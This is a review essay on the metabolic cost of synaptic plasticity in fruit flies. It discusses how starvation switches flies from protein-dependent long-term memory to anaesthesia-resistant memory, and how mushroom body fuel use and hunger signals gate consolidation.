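# The metabolic cost of synaptic plasticity and the control of memory by energy supply

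## Synapses, memory phases and the energy supply of the brain

Synaptic plasticity is a lasting or temporary change in the strength of the connections between neurons, and most neuroscientists think it is how the brain stores what an animal learns. Plasticity uses energy, and much of the research on how animals manage that energy use has been done in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. In *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory*, Plaçais and Preat (2013) found that a starving fly can still learn that a smell predicts an electric shock and remember it a day later, but stops forming its most durable memory of the danger.

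### How a synapse stores a memory

A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. The sending cell releases a chemical transmitter, the transmitter binds to receptor proteins on the receiving cell, and charged ions flow in through channels that the receptors open. The strength of a synapse is the size of the response to one such release. A signal's route through the brain depends on which synapses are strong, so a change in strength after an experience can change what the animal does next time.

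Biologists can follow this step by step in the fly. *What could evolve in the evolution of memory?* (Leadbeater and Watrobska, 2025) reviews the circuit. A smell activates a small and distinctive subset of neurons in the mushroom body, the paired structure where the insect brain links smells to outcomes. These neurons connect to output neurons, some of which drive the fly towards a smell and some away from it. An electric shock activates a separate group of neurons, which release dopamine onto the mushroom body close to the approach outputs. When smell and shock coincide, the dopamine sets off a chain of reactions that weakens the synapses between the active mushroom body neurons and the approach outputs. The smell later activates the same mushroom body neurons, but they now drive approach less strongly, and the fly turns away. Sugar activates a different group of dopamine neurons, which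 lie beside the avoidance outputs and weaken the synapses onto those instead, so in both cases the memory is largely a pattern of weakened synapses.

Work on mammals has concentrated on how synapses strengthen. When an experimenter stimulates the fibres leading to a synapse with a rapid burst of pulses, the synapse responds more strongly for some time afterwards, an effect called long-term potentiation (LTP). Early LTP fades within minutes to hours, while late LTP lasts for hours, days or even months. According to the review *Synapses tagged, memories kept*, which form occurs depends on whether the neuron makes new proteins.

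A quick change to a synapse fades because it only modifies existing molecules, and those modifications are reversed and the molecules replaced. *Metabolic constraints on synaptic learning and memory* (Karbowski, 2019) describes the process in a typical excitatory synapse in the rat. Calcium flows into the receiving side and switches on enzymes, the enzymes attach phosphate groups to proteins already present, and the number of receptors in the membrane changes. These steps are fast and reversible. About a tenth of the receptors move in and out of the membrane each minute, and the proteins in the dense patch beneath the receiving membrane have an average half-life of 3.67 days. Newly made proteins can stabilise the altered synapse. *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis* summarises many experiments showing that without these new proteins, synapses in the hippocampus,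 a region of the mammalian brain that memory depends on, eventually return to their original strength.

However, late LTP is more than a continuation of early LTP. In *Dissecting the molecular triggers of early and late long-term potentiation*, blocking the enzyme CaMKK from three hours after stimulation abolished the late phase. A related enzyme, CaMKII, could drive the rapid remodelling of the synapse, but the late phase could arise without it. Neurons must also deliver new proteins to the synapse, and they make many of these in the cell body, which may be hundreds of micrometres away.

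Consolidation is the whole process that turns a fresh, fragile memory into a stable one. Leadbeater and Watrobska point out that protein-dependent memory begins to form during training, in parallel with short-term memory, and that in rats some drugs abolish the memory of a shock in the hours after training but leave it intact the next day. The term is therefore misleading in suggesting a single path from short-term to long-term storage.

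### The standard fly experiment

Most of the fly results on energy come from one procedure, which varies the timing of training but not its content. Plaçais, de Tredern and colleagues (2017), in *Upregulated energy metabolism in the Drosophila mushroom body*, use a typical version. In each cycle, groups of 40 to 50 flies spend one minute in a stream of air carrying an odour while they receive twelve 60-volt shocks. Forty-five seconds later, they spend a minute with a second odour and no shock. Massed training consists of five cycles in a row, and spaced training adds 15 minutes of rest between cycles. A control group gets the odours and the shocks at separate times, so it has the same sensations but nothing to associate.

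Experimenters usually test the flies 24 hours later in a T-maze, where the flies choose between two arms, each carrying one of the two odours. If they split evenly, the score is zero. Since flies might prefer one odour regardless of training, the experimenters train a second group with the roles of the odours reversed and average the two scores. This training is a form of aversive learning, in which a cue predicts harm. Appetitive learning uses the same apparatus with sugar in place of shock.

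Both schedules leave the flies with a memory a day later, so the score alone does not show which kind of memory they have. Tully, Preat and colleagues (1994), in *Genetic dissection of consolidated memory in Drosophila*, used a drug and a mutation to separate two components. Long-term memory (LTM) showed no appreciable decay over seven days, and it did not form in flies fed cycloheximide, a drug that stops cells making proteins. Anaesthesia-resistant memory (ARM) was gone within four days. Cycloheximide had no effect on it, but a mutation in the gene *radish* disrupted it. ARM is named for another test, in which flies are chilled until they are immobile. Chilling erases a memory formed moments before, and ARM is the part that survives if the chilling comes a couple of hours after training.

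Later work added more tools. *Induction of a dominant negative CREB transgene specifically blocks long-term memory* (1994) used an engineered gene to block CREB, a protein that switches other genes on. Plaçais and Preat used the drug pCPA, which stops production of the transmitter serotonin, and mutations in the genes *crammer* and *tequila*.

| Interference | Effect on LTM | Effect on ARM | Source |
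|---|---|---|---|
| Cycloheximide | Blocks it | None | Tully and colleagues |
| *radish* mutation | None | Disrupts it | Tully and colleagues |
| CREB blocked | Blocks it | None | *Induction of a dominant negative CREB transgene specifically blocks long-term memory* |
| pCPA | None | Impairs it | Plaçais and Preat |
| *crammer* or *tequila* mutation | Impairs it | None | Plaçais and Preat |

Experimenters can use these tools to identify a type of memory by what disrupts it. If cycloheximide does not change the scores of flies given spaced training, their memory is not LTM. This is how Plaçais and Preat could tell that starved flies had switched to ARM, even though the flies still scored reasonably well.

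The scheme is less tidy than the table suggests. In *Cold Shock Disrupts Massed Training-Elicited Memory in Drosophila*, Bourouliti and Skoulakis (2022) found that chilling flies two hours after massed training impaired the memory, whereas ARM by definition withstands chilling. They concluded that massed training produces a separate memory that also needs no new proteins, though much of the literature still calls both ARM. The distinction matters fairly little for questions about energy, because the relevant contrast is between memories that need new proteins and memories that do not.

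The usual test of LTM doesn't show which odour the flies have learned about. They choose between the shocked odour and the safe one, so they could do well by avoiding the first, approaching the second, or both. Jacob and Waddell (2020), in *Spaced Training Forms Complementary Long-Term Memories of Opposite Valence in Drosophila*, tested each odour against a new one. After spaced training the flies avoided the shocked odour and also approached the safe one. Cycloheximide removed the approach to the safe odour and left the avoidance largely intact, while the *radish* mutation did the reverse. The approach memory took up to 14 hours to appear and was still there at 96 hours, when the avoidance had gone.

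If that is right, the part of the memory that needs new proteins is knowledge of what is safe, and a starving fly that gives up LTM may be giving up something other than its fear. But this is hard to reconcile with Plaçais and Preat's finding that pCPA, which impairs ARM, did not affect the memory of well-fed flies after spaced training. If half of that memory was ARM, pCPA should have lowered their scores. The two groups used different methods of interference and slightly different training, and it is unclear which difference explains the mismatch. "Aversive LTM" remains the usual name for the protein-dependent memory that follows spaced training with shock.

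### Where the energy comes from

Cells power their work with ATP, a small molecule that releases energy when it loses a phosphate group and that the cell must then recharge. The brain gets the energy for recharging mostly from glucose. A cell first splits glucose into pyruvate through glycolysis, which yields a little ATP. Its mitochondria, the compartments that burn fuel with oxygen, then use the pyruvate to make far more. Neurons have long, thin extensions and cannot rely on ATP made in the cell body, so they move mitochondria to where demand is highest, including synapses, as *Brain energy metabolism in neurodegenerative disease* describes.

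Neurons get help with their energy supply from glia, the other main class of brain cell, which surround them and also take up glucose. According to an influential hypothesis about mammals, the astrocyte–neuron lactate shuttle, star-shaped glia called astrocytes partly break down glucose and pass the resulting lactate to neurons, which burn it. Several studies have found that long-term memory relies on this transfer. Others have found that active neurons preferentially take up glucose directly, and the dispute remains unresolved.

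In flies, the molecule involved is alanine. Rabah, Francés and colleagues (2023), in *Glycolysis-derived alanine from glia fuels neuronal mitochondria for memory in Drosophila*, lowered the activity of one gene at a time in the mushroom body neurons of adult flies. Interfering with glycolysis or the use of lactate in these neurons did not impair LTM, but the loss of an enzyme that converts the amino acid alanine into pyruvate did. The same enzyme also works in reverse, and removing it from the glia that wrap the neurons' cell bodies impaired LTM as well. So these glia make alanine from glucose and pass it to the neurons, whose mitochondria burn it as pyruvate. Memory after massed training did not depend on the enzyme. A less stable memory, which forms after a single cycle of training and fades within a day, did depend on it, so extra work by the mitochondria is not unique to LTM.

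Rabah and colleagues also traced a second supply route, which serves only LTM. Glia pass glucose itself to the neurons, which send it into the pentose phosphate pathway, a set of reactions that yields building materials and protective molecules rather than ATP. Some of the extra sugar a fly eats may therefore be raw material, which makes it harder to estimate from the fly's appetite how much energy a memory uses. Silva, Mantha and colleagues (2022), in *Glia fuel neurons with locally synthesized ketone bodies to sustain memory*, found that mushroom body neurons in starved flies burn ketone bodies, a substitute fuel that neighbouring glia produce, and that this sustains aversive memory.

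The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but accounts for about 20% of its energy use at rest. *The restless brain* cites estimates that 60 to 80% of the brain's energy supports signalling between neurons, but warns that their basis should be treated with caution. *Synapses* reviews an early and widely used energy budget for the rat's cortex, which assumed that neurons fire four times a second. That budget assigned 47% of the energy to the electrical pulses that travel along neurons, 34% to currents in the receiving cells, 13% to keeping resting cells charged, and 6% to recycling transmitter and handling calcium on the sending side. Later measurements showed that the pulses use less energy than this, which leaves synapses with a larger share.

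None of those four entries covers the energy needed to change a synapse, as opposed to using one. Karbowski estimates that plasticity uses roughly 4 to 11% as much energy as fast excitatory transmission. *The restless brain* reports that a mental task often raises the brain's total energy consumption by less than 5% over the resting level. An animal could therefore use extra energy to form a memory without the increase being visible in a measurement of the whole brain.

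### Three questions about energy and memory

Three claims are easily confused: memory uses energy, hungry animals lack the energy for memory, and hunger switches memory off. Evidence for one may not support the others.

Forming a memory almost certainly uses energy, but it is unclear whether it uses enough to matter to the animal. *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila* (Mery and Kawecki, 2005) found that flies that had formed LTM coped less well with extreme stress, such as drying out, but flies that had formed ARM showed no such deficit. This is evidence that forming LTM harms the whole animal, but weaker evidence that the harm comes from using energy, because a fly that is drying out is short of water.

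Testing whether an energy shortage stops memory requires a different experiment, in which the animals are starved before training. If the memory then fails to form, the neurons may have been unable to make enough ATP, or some circuit may have shut down consolidation while there was still enough ATP. Starved flies form LTM of an odor paired with sugar after a single training cycle, so hunger evidently does not leave them unable to form a lasting memory. But this training includes a meal, and Plaçais and Preat suggest that the meal provides more energy than forming the memory uses, so the result does not settle the question.

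The remaining possibility is that signals of the animal's energy state control memory, regardless of the actual supply. Control of consolidation by the energy state, or by signals of it, is called energy gating. Plaçais and colleagues proposed a way to distinguish control from support. In a fly trained too briefly to form LTM, artificially raising the rate of fuel use in the mushroom body should produce LTM if a high rate triggers it, but have no effect if a high rate only supports it.

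Feeding experiments cannot cleanly separate the effect of a signal from that of the energy supply, because a meal changes both. *Insulin signaling represents a gating mechanism between different memory phases* reports that fly larvae given sugar formed a protein-dependent memory after only three training trials, whereas larvae given three spaced trials without sugar did not. This suggests control by a signal, but the sugar was also fuel. Separating the two effects requires altering the hormone, or the neurons that respond to the meal, while keeping the food the same.

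## The view that lasting memory is an expense starving flies avoid

One reading of the fly experiments is that forming LTM uses up something a fly needs to stay alive, so a starving fly does better to stop forming it and rely on ARM, which uses less. For this to be right, forming LTM must shorten the life of a fly that is living on its reserves, and starving flies must stop forming it for that reason.

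### What one memory costs

In 2005, Mery and Kawecki tested whether forming LTM shortens flies' survival without food and water. They trained flies to associate an odour with a mechanical shock, using spaced training to form LTM in some and massed training to form ARM in others. They then removed all food and water and recorded how long the flies lived. Fagan (2005) reported for the news site Alzforum that flies that had formed LTM died about 4 hours, or 19%, earlier than control flies, while flies that had formed ARM lived as long as the controls. *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it* (Jiang, Foyard and van Rossum, 2024) reports that females survived 26 hours without LTM and 22 hours with it.

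Repeated shocks could weaken a fly even if it learns nothing, so Mery and Kawecki exposed other flies to the shock and the odour separately to measure and subtract this harm. *Estimating the energy requirements for long term memory formation* (Girard, Jiang and van Rossum, 2023) puts the remaining loss at about 20%. The massed training group serves as a second control, because those flies also experienced the odour and the shock together and learned to avoid the odour. Learning in general therefore cannot explain the early deaths.

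Girard and colleagues still doubt that the correction removed everything, because training may change a fly's behaviour or physiology in ways that odours and shocks presented separately do not. For example, a fly that has learned to expect a shock might struggle each time the odour returns. Fagan concluded that making proteins weakened the flies, but the experiment does not establish this. Mery and Kawecki compared two training schedules and the memories they produce, so the difference in survival could come from any step that only LTM involves.

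The flies in this experiment had neither food nor water, and thirst probably killed them first, though later papers often describe it as a starvation experiment. Mery and Kawecki's control females lived for about 26 hours. When Plaçais and Preat starved flies but let them drink, the flies could still take a memory test after more than 45 hours without food. The flies came from different laboratories, but the gap is large. So the missing 4 hours may mostly reflect how fast the flies dried out. Energy use could still explain the loss, since a fly that burns more fuel needs more oxygen and loses more water through its breathing holes. But the link between memory and energy would then be indirect, which makes it harder to convert the lost hours into joules.

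If LTM didn't deplete the fly's resources, it would be hard to see why flies also have ARM, a consolidated memory that lasts only a few days. Mery and Kawecki suggest that evolution has kept ARM partly because it avoids this depletion. Their explanation doesn't depend on which resource the fly runs short of.

### Flies bred for better memory

If memory takes a lot of energy, flies bred to learn better should do worse at something else. Mery and Kawecki began testing this before the 2005 experiment. They let flies lay eggs on orange and pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. They then bred from the flies that still avoided that fruit several hours later, when the quinine was gone. Within 20 generations, the selected lines learned much better than unselected ones.

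In 2003 Mery and Kawecki reported that the larvae of flies bred this way had become poorer competitors. In their 2004 paper, *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, they treat this as a cost of having the ability to learn, which a fly might bear even if it never used the ability. The extra energy could go into building and maintaining nervous tissue, for example. In the 2004 experiment they looked for a cost of using the ability.

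They put flies from five selected and five unselected lines into cages, with 50 males and 50 females in each. Every day for 24 days, half of the cages had three hours with quinine in one fruit, three hours with clean fruit, and a night on plain jelly with a little yeast, which kept the flies slightly short of food. The quinine alternated between fruits from day to day, so the flies had to keep relearning which one to avoid. The other cages had the same routine without quinine. From about day 12, the selected flies that had to learn laid progressively fewer eggs than flies of the same lines that did not. The unselected flies, which hardly learned at all, showed no such drop, so quinine alone can't explain it.

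Mery and Kawecki offer two explanations, which are that learning used energy or that the flies became confused. After many reversals, old memories may have interfered with new ones and made it harder for the flies to decide where to lay. The selected flies' learning scores peaked around day 12 and then fell, which would fit either explanation equally well. The routine did not kill the flies any sooner, as about 70% were still alive at the end, with no difference between the groups. If learning did use extra energy here, the flies laid fewer eggs as a result.

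*Learning ability and longevity* reports a clearer effect on lifespan. Fly populations selected for better learning lived on average 15% shorter lives than unselected controls, and flies selected for long life learned almost 40% less well when young. Yet selection for learning did not change how well the flies withstood drying out, the kind of stress under which forming LTM shortened survival in 2005. This is compatible with the 2005 result if forming a memory lowers a fly's resistance to drying out but being able to form one does not. The results do suggest that the shorter lives have a different cause from the 4 hours of survival lost after spaced training.

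Lagasse, Moreno and colleagues (2012), in *Functional and evolutionary trade-offs co-occur between two consolidated memory phases*, bred flies for one kind of memory at a time. Lines with better LTM had worse ARM, and vice versa. Males with improved LTM also died younger, while males with improved ARM lived longer, as one would expect if LTM uses more energy. However, selection had no effect on female longevity, although females were among the flies that died sooner after forming LTM in the 2005 study. An energy shortage would not obviously shorten the lives of only one sex. A gene can also affect memory and ageing by separate routes, so a link between the two in selected lines need not involve energy.

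The conflict between the two kinds of memory may also be unique to flies. *What are the costs of learning?* reports only modest trade-offs in a parasitoid wasp bred for fast learning, and no sign that one type of memory had improved while another declined. The breeding experiments make it plausible that better memory has biological drawbacks, but they are much weaker evidence about energy than the survival experiments.

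### How starved flies switch to a cheaper memory

In 2013, Plaçais and Preat studied how flies respond to the energy cost of lasting memory. They gave flies only water for 21 hours before spaced training and for the 24 hours between training and the test, and identified the type of memory the flies had formed by what disrupted it.

Among fed flies, the LTM mutants *crammer* and *tequila* remembered much less than normal flies, but among starved flies they remembered just as much. Cycloheximide lowered the scores of fed flies only, and the ARM blocker pCPA lowered the scores of starved flies only, so the starved flies were relying on ARM.

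A test that finds no effect in starved flies may just have been too weak to detect one. It is more informative to test whether starvation changed the effect of each mutation or drug. It did in all four comparisons, with p-values from 0.006 to 0.044. Three of the four results are only moderately convincing alone, but the mutations and drugs interfere with memory in different ways, and the results all suggest the same switch. The pCPA result is particularly useful because it is a positive finding in starved flies.

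Starved flies formed stronger ARM than fed flies, both after a single cycle of training and after massed training, so hunger had not simply made the flies worse at learning. Starving them for 18 or 24 hours before training gave similar results to 21 hours, and feeding them sugar just before training restored LTM. Such a quick recovery would be surprising if starvation had damaged the neurons involved.

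Plaçais and Preat traced the switch to two pairs of dopamine neurons, MV1 and MP1, that connect to the mushroom body. Their laboratory had already found that during the rest intervals of spaced training, these neurons become active together in slow, regular waves, which suppress the formation of ARM and allow LTM to form. Plaçais and Preat watched the neurons under a microscope, using a protein that glows when calcium rises inside the cell, a sign of activity. The waves were large in fed flies after spaced training and mostly missing in starved ones. Even before training, the neurons were less active in starved flies.

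### Forcing the memory back on

Plaçais and Preat tested whether the loss of the waves prevented LTM or was only a symptom of hunger. They used flies whose dopamine neurons carried an ion channel that opens above 28°C. They trained starved flies at 25°C and blew air at 31°C over them for the first minute of each rest interval, which is enough to start 15 to 30 minutes of waves. These flies formed a memory that cycloheximide reduced, so LTM had returned. When they kept the channel out of three pairs of dopamine neurons, including MV1 and MP1, the same heating did not restore LTM.

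This is good evidence against the simplest explanation for the loss of LTM, that starving neurons do not have enough ATP to build a lasting memory. After most of a day without food, the flies still had enough energy to form LTM once a few neurons were active, so whatever stops LTM in a starving fly acts before that energy runs out.

The flies died sooner as a result. Plaçais and Preat repeated the procedure, removed the flies' water as well as their food, and timed how long each one survived. Flies that had spaced training with their dopamine neurons switched on survived for about 30% less time than flies that had the same training and heating but no working channel in those neurons (36 flies per group). Switching the neurons on did not affect survival when the flies had no training or received the odours and shocks separately. The early deaths therefore required both training that a fly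 could learn from and the activity that turns that learning into LTM.

This is the best single piece of evidence for the expense view. It improves on the 2005 experiment in one respect, because both groups had spaced training with the odour and shock together, so differences between training schedules can't explain the result. Plaçais and Preat consider the early deaths "unequivocally attributable" to forming LTM, which seems a little too strong. The flies again had no water, and the experimenters measured survival, not energy use. The MP1 neurons also do more than control LTM. In an earlier study, blocking them made fed flies behave as though hungry when recalling where food was, so switching them on might have made a starving fly behave as though it had eaten. This can't be the whole explanation, because the heating alone did no harm, but the neurons may have some other effect that appears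 only when the fly is also learning.

One could narrow this down by giving the heated flies cycloheximide. If they then survived as long as the others, the energy-intensive step would be one that needs new proteins. But the drug would also stop protein production in the rest of the body, so even that result would need careful interpretation.

The 30% loss is larger than the 19% that Fagan reported for normally fed flies. If forming LTM uses a roughly fixed amount of energy, it should take a larger share of a starved fly's remaining energy. The two experiments differed in too many ways for this comparison to be strong evidence, but the difference is in the direction the expense view predicts.

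### Why a starving fly might do better without LTM

LTM lasts for at least a week, but a starving fly may not live long enough to get much of the benefit. ARM lasts about a day and has no measurable effect on survival. By switching from LTM to ARM when food runs out, a fly keeps most of the protection it can use and saves energy it may need to survive. It can form LTM again when it finds food.

Plaçais and Preat call this an adaptive response, and distinguish it from the memory problems that malnutrition or infection can cause, which do not help an animal cope. That description is reasonable, because starvation strengthens one kind of memory while removing another, sugar reverses the change, and flies die sooner if an experimenter overrides it. But a trait is adaptive in the evolutionary sense only if animals that have it leave more offspring. Survival time in a laboratory tube is a rough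 substitute for counting offspring, particularly when the flies cannot look for food.

Jiang and colleagues tested the logic of the argument in a simulation. Each day, a simulated fly met an odour that could kill it if it approached, and it also ran a risk of starving that rose steeply as its reserves fell. Flies with small reserves lived longer if they used only ARM. Flies with large reserves lived longer with LTM, provided that the energy a memory used was proportional to the change in the synapses. Deadlier odours lowered the reserves at which LTM became the better option. If real flies switch between the two by weighing danger against hunger, a strong enough shock should make even a starved fly form LTM, which an experiment could test. Jiang and colleagues had to assume how the risk of death depends on reserves, so the simulation does not show that real flies are in the range where switching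 would help them live longer.

Starved flies still form LTM of an odour paired with sugar, which is an obvious difficulty for this view. Plaçais and Preat answer that the meal provides more energy than forming the memory uses. In support, they cite work showing that flies form lasting memories only of nutritious rewards. A substance that tastes sweet but has no calories leaves them with a short-term memory, as expected if the meal has to supply the energy for a lasting one.

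That explains how flies can form this kind of memory while hungry, but not why they must be hungry to form it. A well-fed fly has more energy to spare for LTM, yet flies form appetitive LTM only if they have gone without food beforehand. Jiang and colleagues' simulation did not explain this, and they suggested that LTM might use some other scarce resource or have some other drawback. Part of the answer may be that a full fly has little interest in sugar. But hunger also affects how stable the memory is. *Octopamine integrates the status of internal energy supply* reports that chilling flies shortly before the test erased a food memory formed after 16 hours of starvation, but not one formed after longer starvation. Mutant flies that cannot make the transmitter octopamine formed the stable kind after only 16 hours. So consolidation of food memories becomes more likely as reserves shrink, and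 octopamine affects how hungry the fly has to be. Neither finding would be expected from the energy demands of LTM alone.

### When fasting helps a fly remember danger

In the same issue of *Science* as Plaçais and Preat's paper, Hirano, Masuda and colleagues (2013) reported what looks like the opposite result in *Fasting launches CRTC to facilitate long-term memory formation in Drosophila*. Flies that had fasted formed a lasting memory of a shock after one training cycle, instead of the several spaced cycles that fed flies need.

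InteractiveFly's *CREB-regulated transcription coactivator*, an entry in an online guide to fly genes, summarises the experiments, which showed that the improvement in memory depended on the length of the fast. Memory a day after training was best when the flies had fasted for 16 hours, and after 20 to 24 hours of fasting it was no better than in fed flies. Memory one hour after training did not improve, so the fasted flies had not simply learned the task better. The improvement disappeared if the flies were not returned to food after training.

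Cycloheximide removed the extra memory, so by that test it is LTM, and Hirano and colleagues call it fasting-dependent LTM. But it was gone within four days, whereas the LTM from spaced training lasts much longer. Both need the gene-switching protein CREB, but the partner protein that CREB needs is CBP after spaced training and CRTC after fasting. In a fed fly, chemical tags keep CRTC out of the cell nucleus, where the genes are. During a fast the tags come off and CRTC moves in. When Hirano and colleagues reduced CRTC in the mushroom body, fasting no longer improved memory, but LTM from spaced training was unaffected.

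Jacob and Waddell later got a similar result in another laboratory. Flies that starved for 12 to 16 hours, had one round of training and then ate still remembered the shock a day later. They avoided the odour that had come with the shock but, unlike flies given spaced training, were not drawn to the safe one. This is another sign that fasting produces a different memory, rather than just producing the usual one more quickly.

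Hirano and Saitoe (2013), in *Hunger and memory; CRTC coordinates long-term memory with the physiological state, hunger*, compared their results with Plaçais and Preat's. Most of the apparent contradiction comes from differences in procedure.

| Time without food before training | Training | Food after training | Protein-dependent memory of the shock | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 16 hours | One cycle | Yes | Forms | Hirano and Saitoe |
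| 20 to 24 hours | One cycle | Yes | Does not form | Hirano and Saitoe |
| Mild fast | One cycle | No | Does not form | Hirano and Saitoe |
| 24 hours | Spaced | Yes | Forms | InteractiveFly |
| 21 hours | Spaced | No | Does not form; ARM replaces it | Plaçais and Preat |

Both groups found that flies do not form a protein-dependent memory of a shock if they go hungry before and after training. They disagree about flies that fast for a day, have spaced training and then eat. In Hirano and colleagues' experiments, these flies formed LTM normally. Plaçais and Preat's account implies that they should not, because the waves in the dopamine neurons have to occur during the rest intervals, before the food arrives. Perhaps a meal soon after training can rescue the memory, or perhaps the hunger was less severe in one laboratory than in the other. To find out, someone could starve flies for 24 hours,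 train them, feed only half of them and give cycloheximide to some of each half, while recording from the dopamine neurons in similar flies.

In National Geographic's *Starving Flies Must Shut Down Long-Term Memories or Die*, Preat said it was surprising for things to be "apparently so clean and simple", but Hirano's results complicate the picture. Hirano and Saitoe acknowledge that it seems paradoxical for a hungry fly to use energy on a memory that a fed fly, with more to spare, does not form after the same training. They suggest that a hungry fly has to search for food, which is risky, and that remembering dangers makes the search safer. Hungry flies also move around more, which uses energy but may lead them to a meal.

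Hirano and Saitoe also offer another explanation for why LTM stops when hunger becomes severe. A fly close to death should care less about danger, because the food it needs may be somewhere dangerous. If so, the energy saved by not forming LTM might be incidental. Plaçais and Preat's results count against this to some extent, since their starved flies formed stronger ARM than fed flies and still avoided the odour a day later. An animal that needed to ignore danger ought to have lost that memory too. But the test maze contained no food, and a starving fly might remember the danger and still go towards the odour if there were food on the other side.

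The expense view is consistent with much of what Hirano and colleagues found. In both groups' experiments, the hungry flies that formed a protein-dependent memory of a shock without an experimenter switching on their neurons had all eaten either just before training or afterwards, as expected if flies can form the memory only when a meal supplies enough energy. But food near the time of training was not always enough, since flies that fasted for 20 to 24 hours before a single training cycle did not form the memory even though they ate afterwards.

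The benefit of a mild fast is harder to explain by how much energy a fly has available. The benefit remained when flies could eat for four hours between the fast and the training, but was gone after six. Hirano and colleagues also produced it without a fast. Flies with a permanently active form of CRTC formed the lasting memory after one cycle of training while fully fed. So did flies with one defective copy of a gene called *chico*. The defect weakens their response to insulin, a hormone whose signalling normally falls during a fast. These flies ate normally and had no shortage of energy, but their neurons received less of the signal that follows a meal.

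## The view that energy use and hunger signals trigger lasting memory

A rival to the expense view is that the rate at which neurons burn fuel, and the hormones that follow a meal, act as signals to consolidate a memory. This view can explain why well-fed flies with a weak response to insulin need only one training cycle. LTM may still use a lot of energy, which may be why flies evolved these controls. But a fly with plenty of ATP could fail to form LTM because it lacked one of these signals. Much of the evidence comes from Preat and Plaçais's laboratory, which also produced the best evidence for the expense view.

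### Appetite and fuel use after spaced training

In 2017, Plaçais and colleagues measured how much flies ate after training. They gave some flies dyed sugar water for an hour, then ground the flies up and measured the colour. They housed others individually with a fine glass tube of sugar water and recorded how far the level fell. After spaced training, flies took in twice as much sugar as flies that had received the odours and shocks separately, and the extra feeding lasted for four hours. Massed training had no such effect.

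Thirst does not explain this, because the flies in the second method could drink plain water whenever they liked, and trained flies drank no more than controls when the dyed water contained no sugar. The trained flies were also no more active than controls, and they had eaten freely before training. Plaçais and colleagues concluded that spaced training has a large effect on the energy budget of the whole fly.

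They then looked for extra energy use inside the mushroom body by measuring how fast its neurons used pyruvate. The amount of pyruvate in a neuron doesn't show this, because a neuron can burn pyruvate twice as fast and still contain the same amount if the supply keeps up. They used flies whose mushroom body neurons made Pyronic, a fluorescent protein that changes colour slightly as pyruvate rises. While imaging the brain of a live fly, they added sodium azide, a poison that stops mitochondria from burning fuel. Pyruvate that the mitochondria would have used then builds up in the cell, and the faster it builds up, the faster the mitochondria were using it before.

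In the first few hours after spaced training, pyruvate built up much faster than after massed training or after separate odours and shocks. Azide also increases pyruvate production, because cells speed up glycolysis to compensate when their mitochondria stop. Plaçais and colleagues used a glucose sensor to check for this effect and found that azide raised glucose use to the same level in both groups. The extra pyruvate after spaced training therefore came from a source other than the neurons' own glycolysis. This fits the later finding by Rabah and colleagues that glia supply alanine, which neurons convert to pyruvate.

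Spaced training did not speed up pyruvate use in the ellipsoid body (a ring-shaped structure in the middle of the brain) or in a cluster of hormone-releasing cells. So the increase was not part of a general rise in the brain's metabolism.

The MP1 dopamine neurons, whose slow waves are mostly missing in starved flies, start the increase in fuel use. When Plaçais and colleagues used heat to activate a small group of dopamine neurons that included MP1 in untrained flies, the mushroom body burned pyruvate faster. This required DAMB, a dopamine receptor on mushroom body neurons. After spaced training, flies with little DAMB in the mushroom body did not use more fuel or eat more, and their LTM was impaired. Their memory after massed training was normal. Flies need a different dopamine receptor, dDA1, to learn about the shock at all, but removing it did not stop the dopamine neurons from raising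 fuel use. The energy response can therefore be separated from the signal that a shock has occurred.

Appetite also depended on fuel use in the mushroom body. Slowing the mitochondria in these neurons made untrained flies eat less sugar, and speeding up the mitochondria made them eat much more. Two kinds of mutant that cannot form LTM, *crammer* and *debra*, still ate more after spaced training. The extra feeding must therefore come from an early step that occurs whether or not LTM forms, so it is risky to treat the extra sugar eaten as a measure of the energy used to form the memory.

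### Two training cycles in place of five

To test whether fuel use controls LTM or only supports it, Plaçais and colleagues artificially increased fuel use in flies trained too little to form LTM. Pyruvate enters the main energy-producing reactions of the mitochondria through a group of enzymes, the PDH complex, which the enzyme PDK inhibits. Flies with less PDK in their mushroom body neurons burned pyruvate faster.

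LTM normally takes at least five spaced cycles. The flies with less PDK had only two, yet a day later they remembered more than control flies did. Cycloheximide removed this improvement, so the improvement was LTM. Slowing the PDH complex impaired LTM after five spaced cycles but did not affect memory after massed training. Comyn, Preat and colleagues later found that a single cycle was enough when PDK was low (*PKCδ is an activator of neuronal mitochondrial metabolism*, 2024).

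These results are evidence that energy use controls memory only if neurons already have all the fuel they need after so little training. If two cycles start the formation of long-term memory but it stalls for lack of ATP, faster mitochondria would rescue it just by supplying more ATP.

Some other results make this less likely. Lowering PDK did not improve memory after the full five cycles, so the extra fuel seems to determine whether LTM forms, not how strong it is. Comyn and colleagues also found that one training cycle raises fuel use about as much as spaced training does, but for less time. After one cycle the rise had gone within three hours, while after spaced training it was still present in the neurons' long output fibres at eight to nine hours and had gone by 24. So the neurons can reach the high rate after very little training, but they don't normally sustain it.

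Comyn and colleagues traced the longer rise to the enzyme PKCδ. Dopamine acting on DAMB activates PKCδ, which moves to the mitochondria and stops PDK from inhibiting the PDH complex. Flies with too little PKCδ in their mushroom body neurons formed poor LTM after spaced training, but lowering PDK as well restored it completely. PKCδ can affect many processes in a cell, but speeding up pyruvate use was enough to make up for its loss.

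This is strong evidence that faster pyruvate use can trigger LTM in a fly that has had some training, but weaker evidence that energy itself is the trigger. Comyn and colleagues list several things the extra pyruvate might do. It might provide ATP for neural activity or for making proteins, or raw material for the proteins themselves. It might also increase the production of reactive oxygen molecules, which neurons can use as signals, or provide chemical groups that change which genes are active. Only in some of these cases would pyruvate act as an energy supply in the ordinary sense. The timing is also a problem, because the experimenters lowered PDK two or three days before training, and the neurons may have built up stocks of something useful by then.

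### A sugar sensor that responds after training

In *Aversive learning hijacks a brain sugar sensor to consolidate memory*, Francés, Comyn and colleagues (2026) found that when flies eat more after training, the extra food helps them form LTM and does not only replace fuel.

Some neurons in the fly brain respond to fructose, a sugar that the body produces after a meal of carbohydrates. These neurons are responsive and encourage feeding when a fly is hungry, but inhibition silences them when it is well fed. Francés and colleagues found that spaced training temporarily lifts this inhibition, even though the flies are full and the training involves no food. The flies then prefer sugar more strongly and eat much more of it. The sugar activates the fructose-sensing neurons, which leads to the release of thyrostimulin, a hormone that triggers consolidation. Thyrostimulin also triggers consolidation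 when a hungry fly learns that an odour predicts sugar.

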